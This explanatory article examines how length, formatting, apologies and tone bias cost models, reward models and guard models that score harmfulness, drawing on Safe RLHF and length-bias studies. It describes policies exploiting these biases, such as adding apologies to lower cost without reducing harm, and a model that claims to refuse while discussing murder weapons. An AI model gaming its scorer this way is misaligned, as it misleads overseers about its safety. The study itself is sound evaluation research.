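# Length, formatting and tone as confounds in learned harmlessness scores

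## What does a cost model score, and when is style a confound?

A cost model is a neural network that scores how harmful a language model's response is. Developers train it on human judgements of safety, then use its scores to steer another language model away from harmful responses and to compare finished models. Other automatic safety scorers include content filters and general chatbots instructed to grade safety. The output of any of these scorers is a learned harm score.

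A cost model scores the whole text of a response, so its score can depend on the text's length, politeness, opening apology or numbered-list format as well as on what the text would help someone do. A style confound is a feature of form that changes the score even when the content is equally harmful. If a cost model has one, a policy (the language model under training or evaluation) can look safer than it is by writing in the style that the cost model favors.

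### From human comparisons to a cost

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) set out the cost model in the form that later work took up. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using people's comparisons of its responses. Crowdworkers first labelled each response safe or unsafe. A response counted as safe only if, read together with its prompt, it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The crowdworkers then ranked pairs of responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

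The two rankings can conflict. In the paper's example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One response answers fully and is well organised, while the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. The full answer ranks higher for helpfulness and the refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Asking the two questions separately also made the crowdworkers more consistent. They agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference, though the safety data still contains a good deal of disagreement.

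To turn rankings into numbers, Dai and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a strength, and the probability that item a beats item b depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(a beats b) = σ(strength of a − strength of b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal strengths give a probability of one half, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. A reward model is a network that assigns such a strength to each response, usually for helpfulness. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible.

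The cost model works the same way, except that the "winner" of each comparison in its data is the more harmful response, so a higher cost is worse. Dai and colleagues started from LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, and replaced its last layer with one that returns a single number.

Comparisons alone leave something open. Adding 2 to every cost changes no difference and so no probability, which means that no particular value separates safe from unsafe. The safety labels fill this gap. Write C(w) for the cost of the more harmful response in a pair and C(l) for the cost of the less harmful one, and let s be +1 for a response with a harmful label and −1 for one with a harmless label. The loss, which training makes as small as it can, is then:

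L = −log σ(C(w) − C(l)) − log σ(s(w)·C(w)) − log σ(s(l)·C(l))

The ranking term is small when the more harmful response has a clearly higher cost. The two label terms are small when harmful responses have costs well above zero and harmless ones have costs well below it. The table shows the loss, calculated with natural logarithms, for an example pair in which the network gives the harmful response a cost of 1.2 and the harmless one a cost of −0.8, and then again with 2 added to both costs.

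| Term | Costs 1.2 and −0.8 | Costs 3.2 and 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking, from the gap of 2 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Label of the harmful response | 0.263 | 0.040 |
| Label of the harmless response | 0.371 | 1.463 |
| Total | 0.761 | 1.630 |

The ranking term is identical in both columns. Only the label terms penalise the second column, where the harmless response has a positive cost. Dai and colleagues interpret these terms as further Bradley-Terry comparisons, against an imaginary response on the border of safety with a cost of zero. Later work does not always use "cost model" to mean a network with this two-part loss. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a cost model that learns only from pairs of safer and unsafer responses, without the labels.

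### What the zero threshold does

A cost above zero means a response is harmful, and a cost below zero means it is harmless. On held-out data, the cost models from the three rounds of *Safe RLHF* training agreed with humans on the ranking of 74% to 76% of pairs and on the label of 85% to 96% of responses. These figures don't identify the cause of each error, which could be a hard case, a careless label or a misleading phrase.

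Some independent evidence supports where the zero falls. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, built a dataset of 265,000 prompt-response pairs on a similar plan, with 19 categories of harm and GPT-4 assisting the human annotators. They asked people to grade the safety of responses, counting grades of 3 or lower as unsafe, and compared the grades with their cost model's scores. The average cost crossed zero between grades 3 and 4. Two responses with the same grade but different styles could still get different costs, which the averages would hide.

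In training, the score acts as a constraint. Ideally, Dai and colleagues wanted a policy with the highest possible reward whose every response had a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this for every response, so they constrained the mean instead:

maximise the mean reward, subject to: mean cost + d ≤ 0

The mean cost must then stay at or below −d. They set that limit at 0 in the first round and at −3 in the second and third. (In *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), d stands for the limit itself.) A multiplier, λ, sets how heavily cost counts against reward. It grows while the mean cost is above the limit and shrinks once the policy is within it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) starts from the same constraint but balances reward and cost while the model generates text, with the model itself frozen.

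Anything that lowers the score helps a policy meet the constraint, whatever the reason. Suppose an opening apology lowered the cost of any response by 1. A policy with a mean cost of −2.5 could then meet a limit of −3 by opening half of its responses with an apology, without making any of them less harmful.

### Other scorers, and why results do not simply carry over

Few studies have directly tested cost models for style effects. Most of the controlled evidence concerns related models, which differ from cost models in training, in output and even in whether a higher score means safer.

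| Scorer | How developers make it | Output | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost model | Train on harmlessness comparisons, usually with safety labels | A number | Higher is more harmful |
| Harmlessness reward model | Train on harmlessness comparisons with the safer response as winner | A number | Higher is safer |
| Guard model | Train a classifier on safety labels, typically for use as a filter | A verdict, safe or unsafe | None |
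| LLM judge | Prompt a general language model with grading instructions | A verdict or a grade | Depends on the prompt |

The harmlessness reward model is the most similar to a cost model, since both use the Bradley-Terry loss. Their scores have opposite signs, so a bias in favour of apologies would raise the reward model's score and lower the cost model's.

A guard model can be trained on the same data as a cost model. Ji and colleagues trained one on the labels of their own dataset, and in their comparison it correctly classified 93% of cases as safe or unsafe, against 78% for Llama Guard, Meta's widely used guard model, and 88% for its successor, Llama Guard 2. Even with shared labels, the two scorers are not interchangeable, because a guard model that only returns verdicts does not register a change until a response crosses its boundary. If a response's cost fell from 2.0 to 0.5, it would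 still be on the harmful side of zero, so a mean cost would include the shift but a count of changed verdicts would miss it.

The meaning of an LLM judge's grade depends on its prompt. Dai and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the harmlessness of two responses on a scale from 0 to 10, with higher grades for safer responses, and told it to ignore length. But they also told it to give higher grades to responses that follow the user's instructions, and said that responses that were already safe should offer more helpful information. A safe response with more helpful information could therefore get a higher "harmlessness" grade even from an unbiased judge. Ji and colleagues, by contrast, told their annotators to treat safety as independent of how informative a response is. A length effect in that GPT-4 judge would thus be a different finding from a length effect in a cost model.

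The scorers also disagree in practice. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, ran eight automatic safety judges on the same 600 responses: five prompted set-ups, two guard models and one rule that looks for refusal phrases. All eight gave the same verdict on only 55.5% of the responses. The crude phrase rule accounts for part of the disagreement, and none of the eight was a cost model. Still, with this much disagreement, a style effect in a guard model or an LLM judge is a reason to test a cost model for the same effect, but it can't be used to estimate how large the effect would be there.

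### Which features of form are confounds?

Whether a feature is a confound depends on what happens when someone changes it. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), a study of general reward models, defines the effect of a feature as the average change in score when that feature changes and the rest of the response stays fixed. For a harm score, the test is whether the score changes when the form changes but the content doesn't. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) draws a related distinction between the causal attributes of an answer, which determine its quality, and the spurious ones, which do not. Which attributes are causal depends on what the score is supposed to measure, and for harm they sometimes include features that look like style.

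Wording and detail can both be part of the harm. Insulting behaviour is one of Ji and colleagues' 19 harm categories, so a cost model should give abusive language a higher cost, even if the abuse looks like mere tone. In their annotation guide, they discuss a request for bomb-making instructions and note that a response becomes less safe as it becomes more accurate and informative. Length is therefore not a confound when a longer response gets a higher cost because the added sentences make the instructions usable.

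By contrast, an apology usually accompanies a safe response without making it safe. Most responses that begin with "I'm sorry" go on to refuse, and a response that only refuses gives a user nothing harmful. But a response can use the language of refusal and still answer the question. In one of Dai and colleagues' test cases, an early version of their policy said twice that it could not answer a question about murder weapons, and discussed suitable weapons in between. They called this pattern partial harmfulness. The correct cost for that response depends on the discussion of weapons, and any reduction for the opening and closing phrases is a style effect.

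Phrase matching is the extreme case of scoring wording instead of harm. Besides an LLM judge, *SafeSteer* (2026) uses a protocol that labels a response as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a fixed list, such as "I'm sorry", "illegal" or "ethical implications". A full set of harmful instructions would count as a refusal if it included a note that the act is illegal. This rule isn't learned, but it shows how a learned scorer would behave if it relied on refusal cues alone. Human rating rules can explicitly exclude this error. In *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of safety in African languages, a response that meaningfully helps with harm is rated harmful even if it includes a disclaimer or a partial refusal.

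Other features, such as bullet points in place of a paragraph, have no regular link to harm. Ji and colleagues' guide credits a list under helpfulness when the user asks for a plan. A cost model should assign the same cost to a piece of harmless advice, or to an insult, in either layout. However, numbered steps may make dangerous instructions easier to follow. Conversely, padding makes a response longer but should not change the cost if it adds no usable detail. Whether length or layout is a confound therefore depends on what else changes with it.

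### Correlation and controlled comparison

Suppose that 100 responses with an apology have a mean cost of −4, and 100 responses without one have a mean cost of 2. Most of the responses with an apology are refusals and most of the others are not, so this gap of 6 would appear even if the cost model ignored apologies. To measure the effect of the apology itself, a controlled comparison scores the same response with and without it, changing nothing else. If a harmful response has a cost of 2.0 without the apology and 0.5 with it, the apology lowers the cost by 1.5.

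Reber and colleagues used an experiment with a general reward model to show how misleading a simple comparison of average rewards can be. They took film reviews and added typing errors only to those that began with a vowel. An opening vowel should make no difference to the reward, but the average reward of those reviews fell as the errors increased, so comparing averages made the vowel appear responsible. Plotting cost against length across a collection of responses can mislead in the same way, because length may correlate with detail, refusal or the habits of a particular policy.

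Controlled comparisons depend on the content staying the same, which is hard to guarantee. When Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rewrite a text in one respect only, it also corrected spelling. They compensated by comparing texts that GPT-4o had rewritten once with texts it had rewritten twice, so that both sides contained the unwanted corrections. Zhou and colleagues instead added a fixed sentence before or after a response and left the original text unchanged. Even then, the added sentence may make a new claim. "I can't help with that" in front of harmful instructions asserts something that the original did not, whereas a solemn remark about ethics mostly changes the tone, so they report the two kinds separately. For scorers that return verdicts, they measure the flip rate, the share of correct verdicts that change when only the style changes.

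### Where the scores end up

A trade-off plot places each policy by its mean helpfulness score and its mean harm score, often a reward and a cost. The Pareto frontier is the set of policies that no other policy beats on one axis without losing on the other, and authors often present a new training method as an advance beyond it. Ji and colleagues made such plots of helpfulness and harmlessness scores for several model families, including Gemma, Qwen1.5 and Llama.

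Dai and colleagues plotted each response as a point. Before safety training, the responses of their starting model, Alpaca-7B, were split almost evenly across the zero-cost line; after three rounds, most were on the harmless side. Crowdworkers also labelled the responses directly, which provides a check from outside the cost model. By their labels, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, so a change in style that affected only the cost model's scores cannot explain most of the shift. Smaller gaps between policies are harder to interpret without human labels, because if style affects two policies' scores differently, their mean scores will differ even when their responses are equally harmful.

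## What have studies of reward models shown about length and style bias?

Much of the evidence on style bias in learned scores concerns reward models for helpfulness or general quality. A higher score from these models is better, unlike a higher score from a cost model.

### Length in three helpfulness datasets

Policies tend to write longer responses after RLHF. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) investigated how much of the apparent improvement from RLHF was due to length. They trained reward models on three sets of helpfulness preferences. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to open questions. Stack contains pairs of answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange, and the answer with more upvotes is treated as better. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses under different instructions, for example with a request for unhelpful output added to one prompt,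 so the preferences are labelled automatically.

They sampled eight responses to the same prompt, calculated the correlation between length and reward, and averaged the results over many prompts. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means that reward rises with length along a straight line. They found correlations of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. Because each correlation compares responses to the same prompt, these figures can't be due to some prompts attracting both long answers and high rewards. Longer answers could still earn higher rewards because they are better.

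| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs in which the longer response is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Pairs that the reward model ranks correctly | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean response length before training the policy, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean response length after training the policy, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
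| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

Of the datasets compared, WebGPT has the weakest preference for longer responses, but its reward model's scores correlate most strongly with length. That reward model is also the least accurate, less than six points better than a rule that always picks the longer response. A reward model can therefore depend strongly on length even when its training data only slightly favors longer responses, at least when it learns little else from the data.

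### Separating length from other gains

Singhal and colleagues then trained a policy against each reward model. The mean reward rose by 0.82 on WebGPT, 0.89 on Stack and 0.94 on RLCD, and the responses became longer on all three. To separate the two changes, they sorted the responses from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide. They calculated the rise in mean reward within each bucket, then averaged these rises, giving more weight to buckets with more responses. This average is the non-length reward gain, and the last row of the table shows it as a share of the total gain.

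Here is the calculation with made-up numbers and two length buckets. Before training, 80 of 100 responses are short, with a mean reward of 0, and 20 are long, with a mean reward of 1, so the overall mean is 0.2. After training, 20 are short and 80 are long, and the bucket means have risen to 0.1 and 1.1, so the overall mean is 0.9. The total gain is 0.7, but the gain within each bucket is only 0.1. The non-length share is therefore 0.1 / 0.7, or about 14%. The rest of the gain comes from writing long responses more often.

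This method needs buckets that contain responses from both before and after training. WebGPT and Stack had little overlap because the trained policies wrote much longer responses. Singhal and colleagues therefore trained further policies with a stronger penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which kept the lengths closer together on WebGPT. The share of the reward gain not explained by length was then 15.1% on WebGPT, 56.5% on Stack and 19.1% on RLCD. The earlier figure of 2.0% for WebGPT is therefore fragile, though length still accounts for most of the gain there and on RLCD. Stack's share may be higher partly because its responses were already close to the maximum length before training, which left less room to gain reward by writing more.

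The calculation also attributes to length the effect of any content that makes a response longer. If a policy adds a correct and useful fact, its response may move into a longer bucket, and the extra reward then counts as a length gain. A low non-length share therefore doesn't prove that the policy only added padding.

### A reward that ignores the content

In a more direct test, Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with a formula:

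reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

A response of half the target length gets 0.5 and one of exactly the target length gets 1, whatever it contains. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. AlpacaFarm, a set of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, judged each trained policy's responses against those of its starting model on 500 prompts.

| Share of comparisons won against the starting model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
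| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy trained on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Policy trained on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight responses from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The formula did about as well as the learned reward on all three datasets. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated annotators may prefer long responses, but the last row of the table suggests that this can explain only part of the result. On WebGPT, the longest of eight responses averaged 141 tokens and won less than half of its comparisons, while the policy trained on length averaged only 118 tokens and won 56%. The pattern was the same on RLCD, so training on length must have changed the responses in some way besides making them longer.

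Singhal and colleagues suspect that the improvement comes from the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Repetitive filler would differ greatly from how that model writes, so the policy has to reach the target length with more descriptive text. When they removed the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, even though the responses became even longer, and it barely changed on Stack. A policy can thus improve under a reward that contains no information about quality, so an improvement after training is weak evidence that the reward model recognised quality.

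### Balancing the data

If reward models learn to favour length because the preferred responses in their data are longer, balancing the data should help. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs of responses by their difference in length, then removed pairs until the longer response was preferred as often as the shorter one in each group.

On Stack this worked fairly well. The correlation of reward with length fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and the reward model still ranked 61.9% of pairs correctly, so it had learned something besides length. A policy trained with it wrote 148 tokens on average, compared with 203 for its starting model, and won 57% of comparisons with the policy trained on the original reward model. On WebGPT the correlation fell to −0.13, but accuracy also fell, to 52.6%, which is barely better than guessing. On RLCD the correlation hardly changed, going from 0.67 to 0.62.

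Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently a reward model ranked each training pair over several passes through the data, to find out why a length preference could survive balancing. Its confidence stayed low on most pairs. In most of the pairs it ranked correctly with high confidence, the preferred response was the longer one. When it ranked a pair incorrectly with high confidence, it had usually scored the longer response higher too. They conclude that a small set of easy pairs may cause the network to rely on length. Balancing equalises the number of pairs in which the longer or the shorter response is preferred, but it doesn't make the two groups equally easy to learn from.

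### Five features and human preferences

These experiments concern length alone, and mostly observe it together with whatever else changes in a longer response. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran controlled comparisons on five features:

- length
- structure, such as a list in place of running text
- jargon
- sycophancy, meaning agreement with whatever opinion the user has expressed
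- vagueness, meaning broad statements that touch on many aspects of a question without giving concrete information

For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had GPT-4o write two versions of a response to each, one with more of the feature than the other. They scored the pairs with four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference data, and collected three human judgements of each pair. They also had three general language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, choose the better response based on quality rather than safety.

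The study measures skew, which is how often a model prefers the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration, which is how often its choice differs from that of the human majority. Overall, the models preferred the version with more of the feature in more than 60% of cases and disagreed with the human majority in about 40%.

The reward models differed most from people on length, jargon and vagueness. They preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. They preferred the vaguer version about 61% of the time, also well above the human rate. In one example, people preferred a specific technical account of a research topic, while the models chose a list of broad headings with little under them.

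The sycophancy results show why both measures are necessary, since similar overall rates can hide different choices on individual questions. The reward models chose the more agreeable version about as often as people did, or slightly less often, yet they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the pairs. The prompted language models had a clearer bias, choosing the agreeable version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

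The reward models preferred the structured version as often as people did, and disagreed with the majority on only about 15% of pairs, the lowest figure for any feature. There is some doubt about this test because the published instruction for producing the less structured version is a copy of the one for removing sycophancy. This may only be a mistake in the appendix, but if GPT-4o received that instruction, both versions may have kept their lists.

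Even if the result holds, list formatting could still confound harm scores. People may reasonably prefer a list because it is easier to read, so agreement with people is a sensible standard for a general reward model. But a harm score is supposed to measure only harm. If annotators' preference for tidy lists influenced their safety judgements, a cost model could match those judgements perfectly and still have a style bias.

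### The link to training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the five features in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When only one response in a pair contained a list, the annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Training on such data encourages a reward model to favour both lists and jargon.

The size of the imbalance doesn't predict the size of the problem, however. Lists had a much larger imbalance than jargon, but the reward models favoured them no more than people did. The reward models chose jargon more than twice as often as people did, although its imbalance was slight. This may be partly because people dislike added jargon when it is the main difference between two responses, whereas in ordinary training data it may appear in responses that show more expertise. The reward model can learn to favour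 the jargon without learning what made those responses better.

The correlations in the controlled pairs fit this account. Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with human preference and +0.36 with the preference of a strong reward model. This comparison doesn't establish that the training data caused the difference, since some of it could have come from the language models that the reward models were built on. Retraining provides better evidence. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the rejected response had the unwanted feature, the average gap in skew between reward models and people fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points.

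### Why one rewrite is not enough

Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE, the double-rewrite method of Reber and colleagues, for their controlled pairs. One film review from the experiment with typing errors shows why the second rewrite matters.

One review began with a vowel, contained many typing errors and had a reward of −7.6. Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make it begin with a consonant and change nothing else. GPT-4o also corrected the errors, and the reward rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that the opening vowel lowers the reward by 2.0. They then asked GPT-4o to rewrite the new version so that it began with a vowel again, and the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites, which both have correct spelling, gives an effect of zero, which is correct for a reward model whose rewards don't depend on the opening vowel.

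Write Re(y, w) for a rewrite of response y, where w is 1 if the rewrite should have the feature and 0 if it should not. For a response that has the feature to begin with, the two estimates of its effect are:

one rewrite: R(y) − R(Re(y, 0))

two rewrites: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

R is the reward. In the first line, only one of the texts has passed through the rewriter, so the rewriter's accidental changes affect the estimate. In the second line, both texts have passed through it. For responses that lack the feature, RATE runs the same procedure in the opposite direction, and it averages the results over the whole dataset.

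The cancellation depends on two assumptions. First, the accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite. If GPT-4o adds a list whenever it lengthens a response and removes the list whenever it shortens one, the estimate counts the list's effect as an effect of length. Second, the accidental changes must affect the reward equally whether or not the feature is present. If correct spelling raised the reward of long responses more than that of short ones, the effects of the spelling corrections would not cancel.

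Reber and colleagues tested the method on a second case where they had a good idea of the true answer. They used a classifier of positive and negative film reviews as the reward model, and a review's length should have almost no effect on its score. They then selected samples of reviews in which length was increasingly correlated with positive sentiment. As the correlation grew, comparing the average scores of long and short reviews showed a larger effect of length, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero.

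A second rewrite cannot restore content that the first one has replaced. In one example from a dialogue dataset, the original response apologised and asked the user to explain what a "task rabbit" was. When asked to make the sentiment positive, GPT-4o replaced this response with an explanation of the Task Rabbit service. The second rewrite made the sentiment negative again but kept the explanation. The reward was 0.077 for the original, 0.108 for the first rewrite and 0.094 for the second. The estimated effect of positive sentiment is therefore 0.031 if the first rewrite is compared with the original, but 0.014 if it is compared with the second rewrite, which is also an explanation. The second estimate is better for explanations, but it no longer concerns the apology. In a test of harm scores, a rewriter might similarly turn a refusal into an answer when asked only to change its tone, so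 someone would have to read the rewritten texts.

### How much of the length effect is real?

Reber and colleagues applied RATE to several of the leading reward models of 2024 and found a much smaller effect of length than a comparison of average rewards suggested. They conclude that "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. This appears to contradict Singhal and colleagues, whose correlations also come from responses that differ in more than length.

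The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Reber and colleagues studied finished reward models that performed well on a public benchmark, whereas Singhal and colleagues trained their own on single datasets, one of which produced a reward model that was right only 61.5% of the time. A weak reward model is likely to rely more on length. The evidence for a length bias in those models is also more than correlational, since balancing the data by length removed most of the WebGPT reward model's advantage over guessing. Bharadwaj and colleagues, who used two rewrites, still found that reward models preferred the longer version far more often than people did. This is compatible with a small average effect on the reward, because a very small difference in score can determine which of two otherwise similar responses is preferred.

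### What should carry over to harm scores

The way a reward model comes to depend on a surface feature is the part of these findings most likely to apply to cost models. A reward model's loss falls whenever it predicts the recorded choice correctly, whether it relies on the quality of a response or on something that usually accompanies quality. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), length can serve as a proxy for quality because preferred responses are longer on average. In harmlessness data, apologies and refusal phrases usually accompany the safer response, so a cost model could similarly learn to lower the cost for those phrases. The sizes of the effects above don't indicate how strongly it would do so.

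The length effect may not run in the same direction for harmlessness as for quality. Its direction varies even among reward models for quality. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found a length bias in all five models they tested, but several of the newer ones penalised verbose answers. The pattern may differ for harm because a longer answer has more room for dangerous content as well as for helpful facts and explanations, while a bare refusal is both short and safe. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a similar asymmetry in training where a checklist determines the reward. Responses that satisfy more of the criteria requiring something to be present tend to be longer, but there is no such relation for criteria requiring something to be absent. Judging harmlessness largely means checking that something is absent. Singhal and colleagues trained one harmlessness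 reward model, and it tended to give longer responses lower scores, which would correspond to higher costs in a cost model.

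## Do longer responses get higher harm scores?

Longer responses get higher harm scores in most of the available results. Even an unbiased scorer would produce much of this pattern, because refusals are usually short and full answers to harmful requests are usually long. It is harder to establish whether length itself affects the score, and no published work appears to have measured this in a cost model.

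Some scorers give higher scores to more harmful responses, while others give higher scores to less harmful ones. Reversing a scale changes the sign of a correlation but not its size, so every result can be restated in terms of harm. A positive correlation then means that longer responses are scored as more harmful. Researchers already convert single scores this way. For example, *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) reports a cost of −4.71 as a harmlessness score of 4.71.

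### A reward model trained only on harmlessness

The most direct test is in an appendix to the length study by Singhal and colleagues. They trained a harmlessness reward model to score safer responses higher, using a preference dataset from Anthropic. The dataset contains about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, according to *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). For the harmlessness comparisons, crowdworkers tried to get harmful responses from a 52-billion-parameter language model, then chose the more harmless of two responses.

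The reward model ranked 68% of held-out pairs correctly. Among responses to the same prompt, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, so longer responses tended to get higher harm scores. This correlation is weaker than the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found for helpfulness, though they describe it as no length correlation, apparently because they did not see the preference for long responses that they had found elsewhere.

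They also trained a policy on this reward model alone. Its responses had not become longer by the time training settled, whereas training on helpfulness had lengthened responses on all three datasets. Singhal and colleagues say this is perhaps to be expected, since short responses, such as refusals, are often harmless.

The policy's outputs eventually "started to look strange", and they conclude that harmlessness has shallow features of its own and shouldn't be the only objective. A policy whose outputs stay the same length may therefore still be exploiting its scorer in another way. They don't describe the strange outputs or name the features, and they acknowledge that the experiment is small. It covers one reward model, which was wrong about nearly a third of pairs, and they report no separate figures for refusals and answers.

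### How refusals alone can produce a correlation

The lack of separate figures matters because responses to one harmful prompt can include both refusals and full answers. Comparing responses to the same prompt removes differences between prompts, but not the difference between refusals and full answers.

Here is a made-up example with costs, where a value above zero means harmful. Equal numbers of responses have each of the four lengths.

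| Response | Words | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | 20 | −3 |
| Refusal | 40 | −3 |
| Compliant answer | 180 | +1 |
| Compliant answer | 220 | +1 |

The mean length is 115 words and the mean cost is −1. To get the correlation, multiply each response's deviation from the mean length by its deviation from the mean cost, add up the products, and divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared deviations:

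r = 680 / √(29,900 × 16) = 0.98

Length has no effect on the harm score among the refusals or among the compliant answers. A 40-word refusal gets the same score as a 20-word one, and the two lengths of compliant answer also get equal scores. A straight line fitted to all these points rises by about 2.3 for every 100 words only because the compliant answers are both longer and more harmful.

The overall correlation can even have the opposite sign to the real effect of length. Suppose the cost model lowers the cost by 0.5 for every extra 100 words within each group. The costs then become −3.0 and −3.1 for the refusals and 1.0 and 0.8 for the compliant answers. The overall correlation falls only from 0.983 to 0.975, although padding any of these responses would now make it look safer.

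Splitting the responses into refusals and answers would expose the bias in this example. It would only partly solve the problem with real responses, because a longer set of dangerous instructions may be more harmful, which would justify its higher harm score.

The mix of prompts also affects the correlation between length and harm. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), reasoning models wrote their own safety training data, and their responses to benign prompts were consistently longer than their responses to harmful ones. A collection that includes benign prompts may therefore contain many long, harmless responses, which would lower the correlation.

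### When one score covers both objectives

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, also studied Anthropic's data but found the opposite sign. They trained reward models on the helpful and harmless comparisons together and plotted the scores of 4,000 responses against length. Longer responses tended to score higher. On the evaluation data, the correlation was 0.39 for a reward model built on BLOOMZ, 0.28 for one built on LLaMA and 0.18 for one built on Alpaca. Reversing the scale would link longer responses with lower harm scores, but these aren't strictly harm scores, because a low score from such a model can mean that a response is harmful, unhelpful or both.

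Training a reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons can reverse the effect of length on its scores, because the model has to fit both sets with a single score for each response. Suppose, using invented percentages, that people prefer the longer response in 60% of the 44,000 helpfulness pairs but in only 45% of the 42,000 harmlessness pairs. The longer response then wins 26,400 helpfulness comparisons and 18,900 harmlessness comparisons, or 52.7% of the total. The harmlessness pairs alone would favour a model that penalises length, while the combined data would slightly favour one that rewards it.

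Two audits of the combined dataset fit this account. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that the preferred response is only 2.87 words longer on average. *SEAL* (2024) reports that refusals make up 4.8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses, so whether a response is a refusal doesn't help predict which one people preferred. This would happen if refusals tended to win the harmlessness comparisons and lose the helpfulness ones, although neither figure is broken down by objective. The length difference is small, but the WebGPT reward model also learned a strong length preference from a slight imbalance.

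The two experiments differ in more than their objective. Singhal and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt, while Shen and colleagues pooled responses to many prompts, so differences between prompts could account for part of the pooled correlation. The starting model also affects the correlation, which was more than twice as large with BLOOMZ as with Alpaca on the same training data.

Shen and colleagues then trained policies with these reward models. On the prompts from Anthropic's dataset, responses became 34% longer for Alpaca, 7% longer for LLaMA and 2% longer for BLOOMZ. The increase was larger where the correlation was weaker, so the strength of a correlation is a poor guide to how much a policy will lengthen its responses.

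The influence of the data is clearer when one research team uses the same method on two datasets. In *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (2024), a policy trained with an ordinary reward model on dialogue summarisation wrote longer responses, which the paper attributes to a bias towards long responses in the preference data. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the safety dataset of Ji and colleagues, a policy trained the same way refused every question in the published examples. Refusals must have scored well with that reward model, but not necessarily because they were short. With another type of reward model, which learns from feedback in words, one version of the policy gave safe, detailed responses.

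### Long reasoning and a guard model

The evidence for guard models comes from much longer texts. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 reasoning models, which write out their intermediate thoughts before a final answer, on harmful requests from two test sets. It used Llama Guard to label the responses. The unsafe responses tended to be longer than the safe ones, and some were extremely long. The paper shows this in a pair of histograms but doesn't give a correlation coefficient.

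Llama Guard was chosen after a preliminary test in which it agreed with human labels on 88.2% of 272 responses from reasoning models. A guard model with that accuracy could still have a length bias. Suppose that each passage of 100 tokens has an independent 2% chance of making the model return "unsafe". A response of 10 passages then has an 18% chance of an unsafe verdict, and one of 50 passages has a 64% chance. The higher chance for the longer response is justified if the flagged passages really are harmful, but it is a length bias if they are false alarms. Overall accuracy can't distinguish these cases, so separate error rates for short and long responses would be needed.

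Jiang and colleagues also changed how long the models reasoned. Making them skip their reasoning gave the best safety results, as one would expect if more text meant more risk. But forcing them to reason for longer, in some cases for 10,000 tokens, also made them safer than they were by default. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the extra reasoning let the models reconsider an unsafe line of thought. Because the content changed along with the length, the experiments show something about reasoning models but not how Llama Guard would score a longer version of the same response.

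### Length among refusals

Looking only at refusals is one way to reduce the problem of mixed responses. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) had a particular reason to do this in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*. Their training method teaches a model to explain why a request is harmful instead of giving a stock refusal, so its refusals are long. If their LLM judge favoured longer responses, the method would look better than it was.

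Researchers gave the same 520 harmful prompts to three versions of one language model, each trained on a different kind of safety response. GPT-4o, following a separate set of instructions, classified 998 of the responses as refusals. The judge then graded harm from 1 to 5, with 5 being the most harmful.

| Safety responses used in training | Refusals | Mean words | Mean harm grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
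| Stock refusals | 315 | 16.95 | 1.09 |
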